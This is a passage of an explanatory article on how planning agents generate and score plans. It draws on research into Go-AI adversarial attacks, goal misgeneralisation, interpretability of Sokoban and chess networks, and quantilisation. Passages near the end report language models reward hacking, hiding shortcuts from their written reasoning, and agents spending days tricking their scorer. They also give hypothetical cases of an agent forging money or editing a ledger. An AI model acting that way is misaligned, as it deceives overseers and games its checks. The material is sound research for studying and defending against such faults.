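| Handling objects with a robot arm | JEPA-WM | 85 | 0 |
| Reaching for and picking up a bottle in a kitchen | DINO-WM | 15 | 0 |
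| Reaching for and picking up a bottle in a kitchen | V-JEPA-2-AC | 10 | 0 |

The team checked the labels on 64 other block-pushing tasks by running 900 of the planner's candidate plans for each task in the simulator. The planner failed 20 of these tasks. Seventeen were search failures, and none of the 900 candidates succeeded in any of them. In the other three, the 900 included a successful plan, but the planner chose a different one.

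With the robot arm, the error was in the predictions. The known solutions led exactly to the goal, so their true distance from it was zero, but the planner predicted an average distance of 0.58, compared with 0.32 for the failing plans it chose. When Jia and colleagues applied the same distance measure to the images that the plans actually produced, it ranked a successful plan above a failed one in 94% of comparisons. On predicted images it did so in 54%, hardly better than chance. A plan can therefore lose the insertion test even though the scorer would have scored its real outcome correctly. To tell a bad scorer from a bad world model, designers have to carry out some plans and score the results.

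### When the labels can be trusted

A known solution can also win or lose the comparison because of an error in its own score. Jia and colleagues work out how large the difference in true cost must be to make this unlikely. Suppose every candidate's true cost is at least Δ higher than the known solution's, and the prediction errors are independent of the true costs, average zero, and have no heavier tails than a bell curve with standard deviation σ. The test then returns the label "search failure" with probability at least 1 − δ if

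Δ ≥ σ · √(8 ln(2(|C| + 1)/δ))

where |C| is the number of candidates. For 9,000 candidates and 95% confidence, Δ must be about 10σ, so the guarantee covers only very accurate models. It also assumes that the candidates don't depend on the errors, whereas this planner draws each round around the plans that scored best in the round before. The team therefore treats the result as a prediction to test.

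The known solution also has to fit within the planner's horizon. In the usual version of the robot-arm tasks, the goal is 100 steps away and the planner looks only 30 simulator steps ahead. In all 44 failures there, the first 30 steps of an expert's solution scored no better than the planner's own candidates. This is weak evidence about the scoring, because no 30-step plan could reach the goal. The team had to build shorter tasks to make the comparison meaningful.

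Finally, each label depends on which successful plan is used for the comparison, and another might have scored better. When the team substituted other successful plans, the label stayed the same in all 20 block-pushing failures and in 49 of 50 robot-arm failures. The larger practical limit is that the test requires someone to know a solution. The designers of the money-earning agent can test it on the licence plan only if they have thought of buying a licence.

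### Why the faults need different repairs

Generating more candidates may help an agent that has never generated a good plan, but an agent that overrates bad plans then has more of them to choose from, as Bakshi and Bose found with their drawer-opening robot. Jia and colleagues quadrupled the number of candidates in each round. In block pushing, successes rose from 62 to 70 out of 96 with DINO-WM and from 68 to 70 with JEPA-WM. With the robot arm, the larger search found plans with lower predicted costs on 108 of 112 tasks, yet successes fell from 45 to 43 with DINO-WM. They rose from 27 to 34 with JEPA-WM, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

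The team also used insertion as a repair, adding 100 recorded action sequences with similar starting and end points to the planner's final candidates. In block pushing, this raised successes from 62 to 78 and from 68 to 82. All 30 extra successes were on tasks where the search had failed, and none of the 10 scoring failures improved. With the robot arm, the planner chose an inserted sequence on one of the 112 tasks with DINO-WM and on none with JEPA-WM.

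Ignoring the scores worked better for scoring failures. On 168 new robot-arm tasks, carrying out the average of the 30 nearest recordings succeeded 127 times, compared with at most 87 when the planner chose among the same recordings by cost. But averaging solved only 3 of the 64 wall tasks, because the recordings went through the door at different moments. It also relied on knowing where the robot's hand should end up. When the recordings were selected by starting position alone, averaging solved 13 of the 168 robot-arm tasks.

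These comparisons are between environments that could also differ in other ways. The team therefore kept the block-pushing task and lowered the numerical precision of DINO-WM's predictor. The scoring labels in the table come from 32 development tasks, and the successes come from 96 new ones.

| Precision of the predictor | Failures labelled as scoring failures | Successes when the search starts from recordings | Successes when averaging recordings |
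|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 22% | 86 | 53 |
| 6 bits | 80% | 57 | 53 |
| 5 bits | 90% | 44 | 53 |
| 4 bits | 91% | 6 | 53 |
| 3 bits | 100% | 0 | 53 |

As the predictions got worse, the same planner on the same tasks went from mostly search failures to mostly scoring failures, and the better repair changed too. The differences at 6 and 5 bits are too small to show exactly where the change happens. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that comparing success rates would have picked the same repair in every setting, so the diagnosis explains why a repair works but wasn't a better way to choose one.

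### Positions where AlphaZero's two outputs disagree

AlphaZero's generator and value function are two outputs of one neural network. Training improves each output separately and does not require them to agree. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023) tested the consequences in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*. They used games small enough to have been solved, so they knew the correct value of every position they examined.

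In noughts and crosses, AlphaZero quickly learned to play perfectly, yet its value function was badly wrong about many legal positions. In some of these, the policy chose the winning move while the value function predicted a loss. The errors were largest for positions that training had rarely or never reached. On a scale where calling a certain win a certain loss is an error of 4, the average error in generalising was 1.44. Rating every position as an even game would have given an error of at most 1.

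Search hid these errors because, near the end of a game, it can reach the final position, where the rules determine the result. AlphaZero's generator also kept it away from many of the positions its value function misjudged. Perfect play is therefore poor evidence that a value function is accurate for plans that its generator doesn't favour.

To find such errors in larger games, Grupen and colleagues had AlphaZero play 100,000 games in which it always made the move to which it assigned the lowest probability. They found 10,241 badly misjudged endgame positions in noughts and crosses on a 4-by-4 board, and 52,768 in Connect Four. Designers could use the same method on other planners to collect bad plans for the insertion test without inventing each one.

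The team measured disagreement between the policy and the value function by turning the value function into a second policy. This policy looks one move ahead and chooses each move with probability proportional to exp(v), where v is the value of the resulting position. On the positions the team had collected, the KL divergence from the ordinary policy to this one averaged 1.41 on the 4-by-4 board and 0.98 in Connect Four.

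These figures overstate the conflict, because v only runs from −1 to 1, which limits how strongly the second policy can favor one move. Suppose one move wins and four lose, and the value function is right about all five. The second policy still gives the winning move only 65% of the probability. An ordinary policy that always plays the winning move then has a divergence of 0.43, although the two outputs agree completely. This may explain why, in the study, a version of AlphaZero that trained from random positions had nearly perfect values but more measured disagreement than the standard version.

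The team reduced both problems by changing the training games. The program sometimes chose its moves using the value function's one-step estimates. For each position, it also trained on whichever rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped copy had a value furthest from the original's. On the collected positions, the average value error fell from 2.63 to 1.20 on the 4-by-4 board and from 2.36 to 1.29 in Connect Four.

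### Go programs that lose to weak opponents

Grupen and colleagues suggest that such inconsistencies may explain why strong Go programs lose to strange tactics. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2022) describes these tactics, which were found by training an opponent against a fixed copy of KataGo. KataGo is the strongest open-source Go program and searches much as AlphaZero does. The opponent could query KataGo's network but not read its parameters, and its training used about 14% as much computing power as KataGo's.

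The opponent plays badly and loses to amateurs. It lures KataGo into building a large ring-shaped group of stones, then slowly surrounds and captures it. A human player could easily save the group. The table gives results against KataGo's strongest network at the time.

| KataGo's search per move | Games the attack won |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 4,096 simulations | 97% |
| 1 million simulations | 82% |
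| 10 million simulations | 72% |

KataGo plays far above the best humans with 4,096 simulations, and searching with 10 million takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. A human expert learned the tactic from the game records and won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

The value function was certainly wrong. For most of a typical lost game it gave KataGo more than a 99% chance of winning, and its estimate often fell only one move before the capture. It is harder to tell whether the generator was also at fault. If nearly every move appears to win, the move that would save the ring scores no better than the others, and the search divides its simulations roughly according to the priors. The saving move then gets few simulations even if the generator proposes it. Adding it to the candidates would not help until the search had followed the other moves far enough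 to find the capture. This suggests a scoring fault, but to settle the question one would have to force the search to examine the saving move and compare its score with the others.

Wang and colleagues tested how much search KataGo needed to find the right move. A Go expert picked ten positions, each the last point at which KataGo could still have won. With the original 1,600 simulations, KataGo ranked a wrong move first in all ten. With 50,000 it ranked a correct move first in five, and with 500,000 in eight. But in five positions from games it had lost with a million simulations per move, KataGo still chose a losing move after a billion simulations.

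The attack had adapted to deeper search. In a sample of 25 games in which KataGo used less search, the capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win. In 25 games with 10 million simulations per move, the average was 8.4 moves. The longer this gap, the deeper the search has to go before a correct result replaces the value function's error.

An earlier attack was much easier to stop. It tricked KataGo, playing without search, into passing when a second pass would end the game in a loss. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of 250 games, and its value function put its chance of winning above 99.5% each time. The policy therefore proposed a losing move, and the value function wrongly scored the result as a near-certain win. With 32 or more simulations per move, KataGo was safe from this attack, presumably because a short search reaches the end of the game and the true score.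 Forbidding early passes also stopped the attack completely, without changing the value function. The team then found the attack on rings by training against KataGo with this rule in place.

### Defences against the Go attacks

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The new networks defended well against the original attack. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained new attacks against these networks and two other defences. One defence was nine rounds in which an attacker and KataGo took turns improving. The other was a Go program that used a vision transformer, a different kind of neural network, in case KataGo's usual network design caused the weakness.

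| Defence | New attack | Simulations per move | Games the attack won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 network | Two-stone gift | 512 | 91% |
| Training on ring positions, December 2023 network | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on ring positions, May 2024 network | Ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
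| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, separately trained attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks require more resources, and more search sometimes helped a great deal, as the separately trained attacker's results show, but every defended program could still be beaten. Humans would find the new rings only slightly different from the old ones and just as easy to handle.

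In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones to capture one back, but a rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture. KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves forbidden by this rule, yet it still misjudges the position. This is a counterexample to the optimist's point that a value function should learn to use whatever the world model represents.

Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. A program that trains only against itself rarely meets ring-shaped groups, so nothing corrects its errors in evaluating them. The value function can then be accurate about the games its own generator produces and badly wrong about different games that an opponent steers it into. This supports the optimist's claim that errors are concentrated outside the generator's habits, but it also shows that those habits give little protection when something else influences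 the situation, as an attacker trained to win did in Go. An agent earning money might encounter unusual situations without any attacker, though probably not ones so well chosen to expose its errors.

### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A change of environment can also expose faults in an agent's generator and value function. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

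The main example in "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" is CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs from left to right past enemies and obstacles to a coin. The coin gives 10 points, and nothing else gives any. In training, the coin was always next to a wall at the right-hand end of the level, so getting the coin and going right earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level. They still avoided the obstacles, so they had kept their skill at the game. They missed the coin somewhat less often than an agent that couldn't detect it, so the coin had some influence on them.

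More varied training reduced the problem. Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which training with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level was enough for agents to find coins everywhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* examines which kind of training makes use of such rare levels.

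An agent's regret in a level is the highest reward it could have earned there minus the reward it did earn. Suppose the coin is away from the wall in 1% of levels. An agent that always runs right and misses those coins earns 9.9 points on average, so training that comes close to the highest average reward can still produce it. But its regret in the unusual levels is 10 points, so training that minimises worst-case regret would not produce it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves a general version of this result. In its grid-world experiments, regret-based methods resisted goal misgeneralisation better than training on randomly varied levels, although they did not always find the policy with the smallest worst-case regret.

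### What the CoinRun actor and critic learned

The CoinRun agents learned by actor–critic training, and Langosco and colleagues tested what the actor and the critic had each learned. They first compared the critic's estimates for 950 images from different stages of a level, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them.

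They then made the end wall permeable. The critic's estimates were highest when the agent was touching the wall and lower after it had passed through. The actor kept moving right and went through the wall all 114 times it got there. The team concludes that the critic had learned to value being at the wall, while the actor had learned to move right.

The experiment clearly shows that the actor's and critic's outputs conflict, but it's less clear that each network has its own goal. In training, an episode ended when the agent reached the coin beside the wall, so neither network was trained on anything past the wall. The actor may simply have continued a behavior that training never corrected. The critic's low estimates past the wall may be due more to the unfamiliar image than to a preference for walls.

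The conflict would still matter in a planner that used the actor as its generator and the critic as its value function. In a level with a permeable wall and a coin halfway along, the generator would mostly propose running through the wall. The value function would score the position at the wall higher, so the planner could reject the longer run and stop at the wall. It would have considered and rejected a plan, but it would still have missed the coin. If designers inserted a plan to stop at the coin, the planner would probably reject that too.

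Both networks thus made the important error of ignoring the coin, and differed only in a detail. They had learned from the same rewards, which never distinguished the coin from the end of the level. This is a single case, but it counts against assuming that a value function will catch its generator's mistakes in new conditions. When the two generalise differently, the value function may reject some of the generator's bad plans, and some good ones, but a mistake they share produces no disagreement that could reveal it.

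*Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that when a generator proposes targets and a separate estimator evaluates them, the estimator can reject targets that result from goal misgeneralisation. But it adds that evaluating a target requires predicting whether and how the agent could reach it, and that these predictions must themselves generalise to the new situation. The estimator must also respond to whatever makes a target worth reaching, whereas the CoinRun critic gave nearly the same estimate whether or not there was a coin.

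## Looking for rejected plans inside networks and in written reasoning

The insertion test requires a list of candidate plans and a score for each, and many agents have neither. If an actor that runs without its critic considers any plans, they exist only as patterns in its activations, the numbers that its units compute. Researchers look for such plans with probes and interventions.

A probe is a simple classifier trained to read some fact from a network's activations. Suppose the money-earning agent is a single network. Its designers record its activations at 5,000 decisions and note whether it bought a software licence within the following week. If a probe can predict the purchases from the activations, the network holds information about what it will do. But it may not use that information, so researchers also intervene by changing the activations to see whether the behaviour changes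 too. If they add the pattern for "buy a licence" and the agent then buys one it would not otherwise have bought, the pattern influences the decision.

Rejected plans are harder to find this way than chosen ones, because researchers train the probe on what the agent went on to do, which never includes a rejected plan. They therefore apply the probe to earlier moments, when the agent may have been planning something else. If the early reading doesn't match the later behaviour, the agent may have dropped a plan, or the probe may be wrong.

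### Routes in a box-pushing game

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used both tools on a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network learned from rewards alone, with no built-in world model or search procedure. It runs through its three layers three times before each move, and each run is called a tick.

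For every square of the board, each layer stores 32 numbers, which we can write as a vector g. The probe computes a score for each of five answers,

l(k) = w(k) · g

and picks the answer with the highest score. The answers are that the next box on this square will leave it going up, down, left or right, or that no box will ever be pushed off it. A second probe does the same for the squares the player will step on. With 5 × 32 = 160 weights, a probe is too simple to solve the puzzle by itself. Probes that saw only the board, without the network's activations, did far worse.

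When the readings are drawn as arrows on the board, they mostly form connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grow over successive ticks, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and several often grow at once. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before its first move, which gave it 15 extra ticks, the readings became better predictions of what it eventually did.

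The network dropped some of its early routes. In one level, it first planned to push a box down a short corridor to a target, which would have blocked the corridor and cut the player off from another box. Within a few ticks, it replaced this route with a longer one that left the corridor open. In other levels, it first assigned two boxes to the same target and then reassigned one of them. These are rejected plans, or at least rejected parts of plans, and the network formed and dropped them before the player acted on them.

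Bush and colleagues show ten such cases, all in levels they designed to make the plans easy to see, so we can't use them to estimate how often the network drops a route in ordinary play. A few of the vanished arrows could be probe errors, but errors would probably be scattered, and these arrows form whole routes that fail for a recognisable reason.

The network also missed some good plans. When the researchers removed a wall during play, which opened a shorter route, the network sometimes switched to that route and sometimes kept the old one. They suggest that it may treat some routes as finished and stop searching. If so, when the network kept the old route, it had never generated the shorter one and so could not have rejected it.

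For the interventions, the team built levels with a short route, which the network normally takes, and a long one. At each step they added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route and its vector for a direction to the start of the long route. The intervention succeeded if the network solved the level by the long route. The table gives success rates over 200 levels of each kind, with vectors from untrained probes for comparison.

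| Layer changed | Player's route, trained probe | Player's route, untrained probe | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The network therefore uses the patterns that the probes read. The evidence is weakest for box routes in the first layer, because results varied a lot among the untrained probes. In the interventions, the researchers also forced the network to drop routes, so the results don't explain how it drops a route by itself.

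### How a route loses

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, answered much of that question without probes for another network of the same design. The values of any one of the 32 numbers across all the squares form a map of the board called a channel, and the three layers have 96 channels in all. Many channels represent a single direction, and a high number on a square means that a box there, or the player, will move that way. The team classed 59 channels as carrying the plan. When they erased the information these channels held from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 57.6%. Erasing it from the other 37 channels lowered the share by 10.5%, while erasing it from 37 randomly chosen plan channels lowered it by 41.3%.

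The network builds a route from both ends. High numbers appear next to boxes and targets, and the connections between neighbouring squares extend the route one square at a time. The network extends routes in straight lines first because going straight is easier than turning.

A route can lose in two ways, the first of which is running into an obstacle. In one large level, the network worked backwards from a target, went straight on at a fork, turned, and hit a wall. The wall produced a negative number, which spread back along the route through the same connections that had built the route. This weakened the route at the fork until the other branch, which led to the box, could grow. When the team forced the numbers at the wall to be positive, the network kept the bad route and planned straight through the wall.

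They repeated this test in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan had lost more than half its strength in one step and the number at a neighbouring square had been negative. Making that number positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold plans 10 to 50 steps ahead, but in only 48.9% for channels that hold the next 10 steps. Negative numbers have other uses in these shorter-range channels, including in the second way a route can lose.

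That second way is direct competition. If two routes leave the same box in different directions, each suppresses the other, and the slightly stronger one soon eliminates the weaker. In a level with two equally good routes, both were visible at the first tick, but only one remained a few ticks later. When the team cut the connections between the two directions, both routes stayed. These connections formed after 19 million of the 2 billion training steps, and the team found similar ones in four other networks trained from different random starts.

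We can observe the Sokoban network considering routes and rejecting them. But it doesn't have a separate generator and value function in the usual sense, because it uses the same number to propose a push and to evaluate how well that push is working. The network also has a value output, which is used in training but not to choose among routes. Taufeeque and colleagues compare the numbers in the plan channels to a learned value function, because these numbers transmit positive and negative evaluations along a route and determine which competing route is chosen.

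These numbers are flawed as a value function because they don't reflect the length of a route. The player loses 0.1 points per step, so a shorter route is worth more. The network usually picks the shorter route only because it finishes building that one first. To test this, the team started the network with two partly built routes, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each two squares short of the target. The network kept the longer route and dropped the shorter one, although the six extra squares lose the player at least 0.6 points. When the longer route was three squares short and the shorter one two, the network kept the shorter one. In ordinary play, the order in which the network generates routes hides its scoring error, much as AlphaZero's search hid the errors in its value function.

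### Moves that a chess network finds and drops

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that works like AlphaZero. Several teams have removed its search and studied whether the policy network looks ahead by itself.

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, collected about 22,500 puzzles that a chess network solves and a weaker version does not. A probe could predict the move the network would make after the opponent's reply with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained copy. The team then replaced the network's activations on one square at a time with those from a slightly altered board. Replacing them in the middle of the network, on the square where that later move would land, had an average effect equivalent to lowering the chance of the correct first move from 50% to 13%. For the most influential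 of the remaining squares, the effect was equivalent to lowering it only to about 37%.

This is good evidence that the network considers what will follow its move. But the evidence covers only the line that the network chose, because the team looked for the correct continuation and kept only puzzles that the network solved. They say they didn't test whether the network compares several lines.

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) studied 609 puzzles with more than one promising line. Disturbing the squares that matter to one line often made the network choose the other, and Cruz concludes that the network considers several lines at once. If so, the unchosen line is a rejected plan. But the network may have turned to the second line only after the disturbance spoiled the first, so this is weaker evidence than finding both lines together in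 an undisturbed network.

Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found rejected moves without altering the network's activations. They passed the activations after each of the network's 15 layers directly to the part that picks the move, which gives the move the network would have played had it stopped at that layer. In many puzzles, the winning move ranked first at a middle or late layer, but a different move ranked first at the end. Using filters like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

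A move could rank first halfway through the network by accident. To check, the team repeated the earlier tests on the forgotten puzzles and found that the network was looking ahead in those too. A probe identified the later move of the winning line with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. The network had worked out at least part of the winning line before it dropped the move.

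In 97.0% of the forgotten puzzles, the network's own value output gave a better chance of winning after the dropped move than after the move the network played. The generator had found a plan that the value function would have accepted, but discarded it before the value function could evaluate it. This is the reverse of the usual worry, which is that a generator will propose plans the value function would reject.

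The program can recover the winning move when its search is switched on. The team tested each forgotten puzzle with the search used in training, and the winning move received the most visits in 99.4% of them. By the standard of the insertion test, the fault is therefore in the generator, because the program prefers the move once the search has examined it. However, the move's low prior means that the search needs more simulations to find it than it would with the priors from the second-to-last layer.

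Sandmann and colleagues think that the late layers drop these moves because those layers are biased toward safe play. Of the forgotten solutions, 87.3% involve giving up material, and in 68.3% of cases the network replaced the solution with a quiet move. To test the explanation, they changed the activations in the second-to-last layer to reduce the weight the network gave to its opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%.

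Besides undoing the rejections, the change let the network solve 34.4% of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, but it also made the network fail 129 that it used to get right. Bold moves succeed far more often in chess puzzles than in ordinary games, so some of the improvement probably comes from bolder play in general. The preference for safety may well help the network in most of the positions it encounters.

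### Candidate rhymes

Language models write one word, or part of a word, at a time, but at least one seems to plan further ahead. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, as it wrote rhyming couplets. In Anthropic's main example, the first line ends in "grab it" and the second in "rabbit". The model was already representing words that rhyme with "grab it" at the line break, according to Time's *How This Tool Could Decode AI's Inner Mysteries*, and it then wrote the second line to lead up to "rabbit". A review of the paper mentions "habit" as another of these words.

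The model represented two endings and used one, but it isn't clear that it rejected "habit." Nobody has identified a score for "habit" or a moment when the model dropped it, as Taufeeque and colleagues could for a route in Sokoban. "Habit" may have been only a weaker association that never became a plan for a line. The example does show that a language model can represent an option that never appears in its text and that a reader of the couplet would have no reason to suspect.

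### Shortcuts that a model writes down

A language model's written reasoning sometimes includes a plan that the model then rejects. For example, GPT-4o-mini mentioned a workaround for a faulty test, then wrote a program that didn't use it. Bush and colleagues compare the routes their network abandoned with the self-corrections that DeepSeek-R1 writes in its reasoning.

Published rates are hard to compare because they depend on how researchers chose the texts. For instance, we can't use the training examples in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* to measure how often GPT-4o-mini declined to cheat, because the team had removed the answers in which it cheated. METR and Redwood Research found OpenAI agents working for days on ways to trick the program that scored them (summarised in Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

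Written reasoning is also an incomplete record, because a model can take a shortcut without mentioning it. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, added hints about the answers to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models in six artificial settings with flawed scoring. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99% of problems, but in five of the six settings they mentioned it in fewer than 2% of their reasoning texts.

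Sandmann and colleagues point to a similar gap between a language model's computation and its final answer. Other researchers have found that a model's late layers sometimes replace a correct answer present in its middle layers, either because the prompt contained false examples or because the model tended to agree with the user. In such cases, the text may not contain any sign of the correct answer.

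These omissions would matter less if models left out accepted and rejected shortcuts equally often. As an invented example, suppose a model considers a shortcut on 400 problems, declines it on 300 and takes it on 100. It mentions the shortcut in half the cases where it declines, but in only 2% of the cases where it takes it. Someone reading the texts would find 150 refusals and 2 acceptances and conclude that the model turns down 99% of the shortcuts it considers, when the true figure is 75%. No study here has compared the two rates, but texts in which a model decides against cheating are poor evidence of how often it cheats.

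### What a written refusal can stand for

Most language models have no separate value function when they act, even if their developers used a critic in training. When a model writes "I could edit the ledger" and then "but that would be dishonest", the same network produces both sentences in the same way. The second sentence counts against the plan, as a low score would, but whether the model writes it depends partly on that sentence's own prior probability. In Byrnes's model of the brain, by contrast, a separate system evaluates each thought.

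A written refusal is therefore good evidence that a system can produce a bad plan in the course of ordinary work and then not carry it out. It is much weaker evidence about whether a learned value function would reject the plan. A model without a separate scorer can't overrate the banknote plan in exactly the way described earlier, but it can make a related mistake by writing a plausible argument that the notes are as good as money.

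Designers can still adapt the insertion test. They write the shortcut into the model's reasoning, let the model continue a few hundred times, and count how often it takes the shortcut. If the model edits the ledger in 6 of 200 continuations, it usually rejects the shortcut once it appears in the reasoning. The designers can separately count how often the model writes the idea unprompted. The result depends on the wording, because a model may continue differently from "I could edit the ledger" than from "the quickest fix is to correct the balance". The test also covers only shortcuts that the model writes down. If the model can take one without mentioning it, the designers have to look for it in the activations or in the model's actions.

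## Choosing what to change: the generator, the search or the value function

Suppose the money-earning agent's designers insert the banknote plan into a search and the search selects it. They could make the generator less likely to propose the plan, make the search favor high-valued plans less strongly, or correct the value function. They could also change the training so that money from forgery doesn't reinforce the steps that led to it. Most of these remedies also make the agent miss some good plans.

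### Choosing at random among the best trusted plans

An agent that only copies trusted people is about as safe as they are, but performs no better. Quantilisation is a compromise between copying people and taking the highest-scoring plan. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published the method in 2016. The designers choose a fraction q and a trusted distribution over plans, such as one that weights each plan by how likely a person is to carry it out. The agent ranks the plans by score and draws one at random from the top q of that distribution.

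If a plan's trusted probability is p, its new probability is p/q if it lies wholly within the top fraction, and zero if it lies outside. No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely. For any kind of harm, therefore,

average harm of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × average harm of the trusted distribution

The designers don't need to know which plans are harmful. Suppose one in a million trusted plans is to forge money, the value function scores forgery highest, and each forgery does $1 million of damage. An agent that copies people then does an average of $1 of damage per decision. With q = 0.01, the agent forges money once in 10,000 decisions, for an average of $100 of damage per decision. An agent that takes the highest-scoring plan forges money every time.

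MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, adds that quantilisation is optimal among methods with the same limit on harm. All the harm might lie in a single plan, so a safe method can't make any plan more than 1/q times as likely as it was originally. Within that limit, a method gets the highest average score by giving the full increase to the top-ranked plans. Taking the best of 100 trusted plans obeys the same limit as q = 0.01, but its choice averages the 99th percentile, compared with the 99.5th for the quantiliser.

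The guarantee only limits harm to a multiple of what the trusted distribution already contains. If one human plan in 500 would ruin a client, and these plans score well, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 could choose such a plan in 20% of its decisions. If one plan in 10,000 leads to disaster, a check of 1,000 ordinary plans would probably miss it, but the agent could cause that disaster in one decision in 100.

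Repeated decisions weaken the guarantee further. Suppose people rent a workshop with probability 5%, then buy a press with probability 1%, then print forged notes with probability 2%. The whole plan has a probability of 1 in 100,000, so an agent that quantilises over whole plans chooses it at most once in 1,000 decisions. But suppose the agent quantilises each step separately, and each of these steps scores highest among the options at that point. Because each step has a probability of at least 1%, the agent takes all three every time.

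*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines another condition for the guarantee, which holds if the score leaves out only a limited amount of benefit, however much harm it leaves out. Otherwise, large hidden benefits and harms can cancel out in the trusted distribution, and the agent may keep the harms and lose the benefits. For example, if half of all human plans have a hidden gain of 1,000 and half have a hidden loss of 1,000, the hidden effects average zero, but the top 1% of plans by score might all be ones with the loss.

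Carey also tested the method on three simulated tasks. In one, the designers wanted a hopping robot to travel far without falling, but the score measured only how far it leaned forwards. A robot trained to maximise the score leaned forwards and fell over. The quantilisers copied the highest-scoring demonstrations, which for q = 0.01 meant about 38 out of 3,835. They did better than full optimisation on all three tasks. But they clearly did better than plain copying only on the hopping task with q = 0.01, and they did somewhat worse than plain copying on the other two tasks. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task to which the guarantee applied. *When to use quantilization* gives a likely reason for such mixed results: the method is worth using only if some fairly common actions are much better than the average one.

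Designers can also restrict how training changes the generator. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that a model's parameters change direction much more in training runs that lead to reward hacking than in clean runs. They limited updates to directions taken from clean training. In tests on mathematical reasoning, this delayed the use of shortcuts and better preserved performance. The method requires clean training as a reference, and a delay may not be enough if training continues for long.

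### Selecting less sharply

Designers can leave the generator alone and draw fewer candidates, stop training earlier, or penalise distance from the original generator. Gao and colleagues found that a distance penalty may do no better than stopping earlier. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) also object that distance has no direct connection to how dangerous a plan is or how hard it is to supervise. For example, a small change to an invoice can be fraud, while an unusual way of organising the work can be harmless. They add that the strength of the penalty is hard to choose, especially if nobody can tell when the agent is exploiting an error.

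Deciding when to stop the search raises the same difficulty. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) had a small language model write up to 512 answers to each school mathematics problem and used a reward model to pick one. The share of correct picks peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% with all 512 answers. On a set of varied reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%. The team could locate the peak because they had the correct answers. Designers with only the reward model's scores would have seen the chosen answer's score keep rising. They would need a separate check to know when to stop, such as the 100 ranked pairs of proposals that Bakshi and Bose used to set the strength of their planner's search.

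A weaker search also gains less when the scores are mostly right. In the earlier example with bell-shaped errors, cutting the search from 10,000 plans to 256 lowers the average gain from 27 to 20. A weaker search also finds counterfeits less often but doesn't rule them out, so an agent that makes many decisions may still come across one.

### Lowering the scores of unfamiliar plans

A pessimistic value function subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from each score:

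cautious score = score − λ × uncertainty

where λ sets the size of the penalty. One way to estimate the uncertainty is to train several value functions, called an ensemble, and measure how much they disagree. Suppose five of them score the programming contracts at 38, 39, 40, 41 and 42, and the banknote plan at 10, 20, 75, 80 and 90. The banknote plan has the higher average, 55 compared with 40. But its scores have a standard deviation of about 33, compared with 1.4 for the contracts. With λ = 1, the cautious scores are about 22 and 39, so the agent chooses the contracts. If all five had scored the banknote plan between 54 and 56, the penalty would have made almost no difference. That could easily happen, because all five learned from the same payments.

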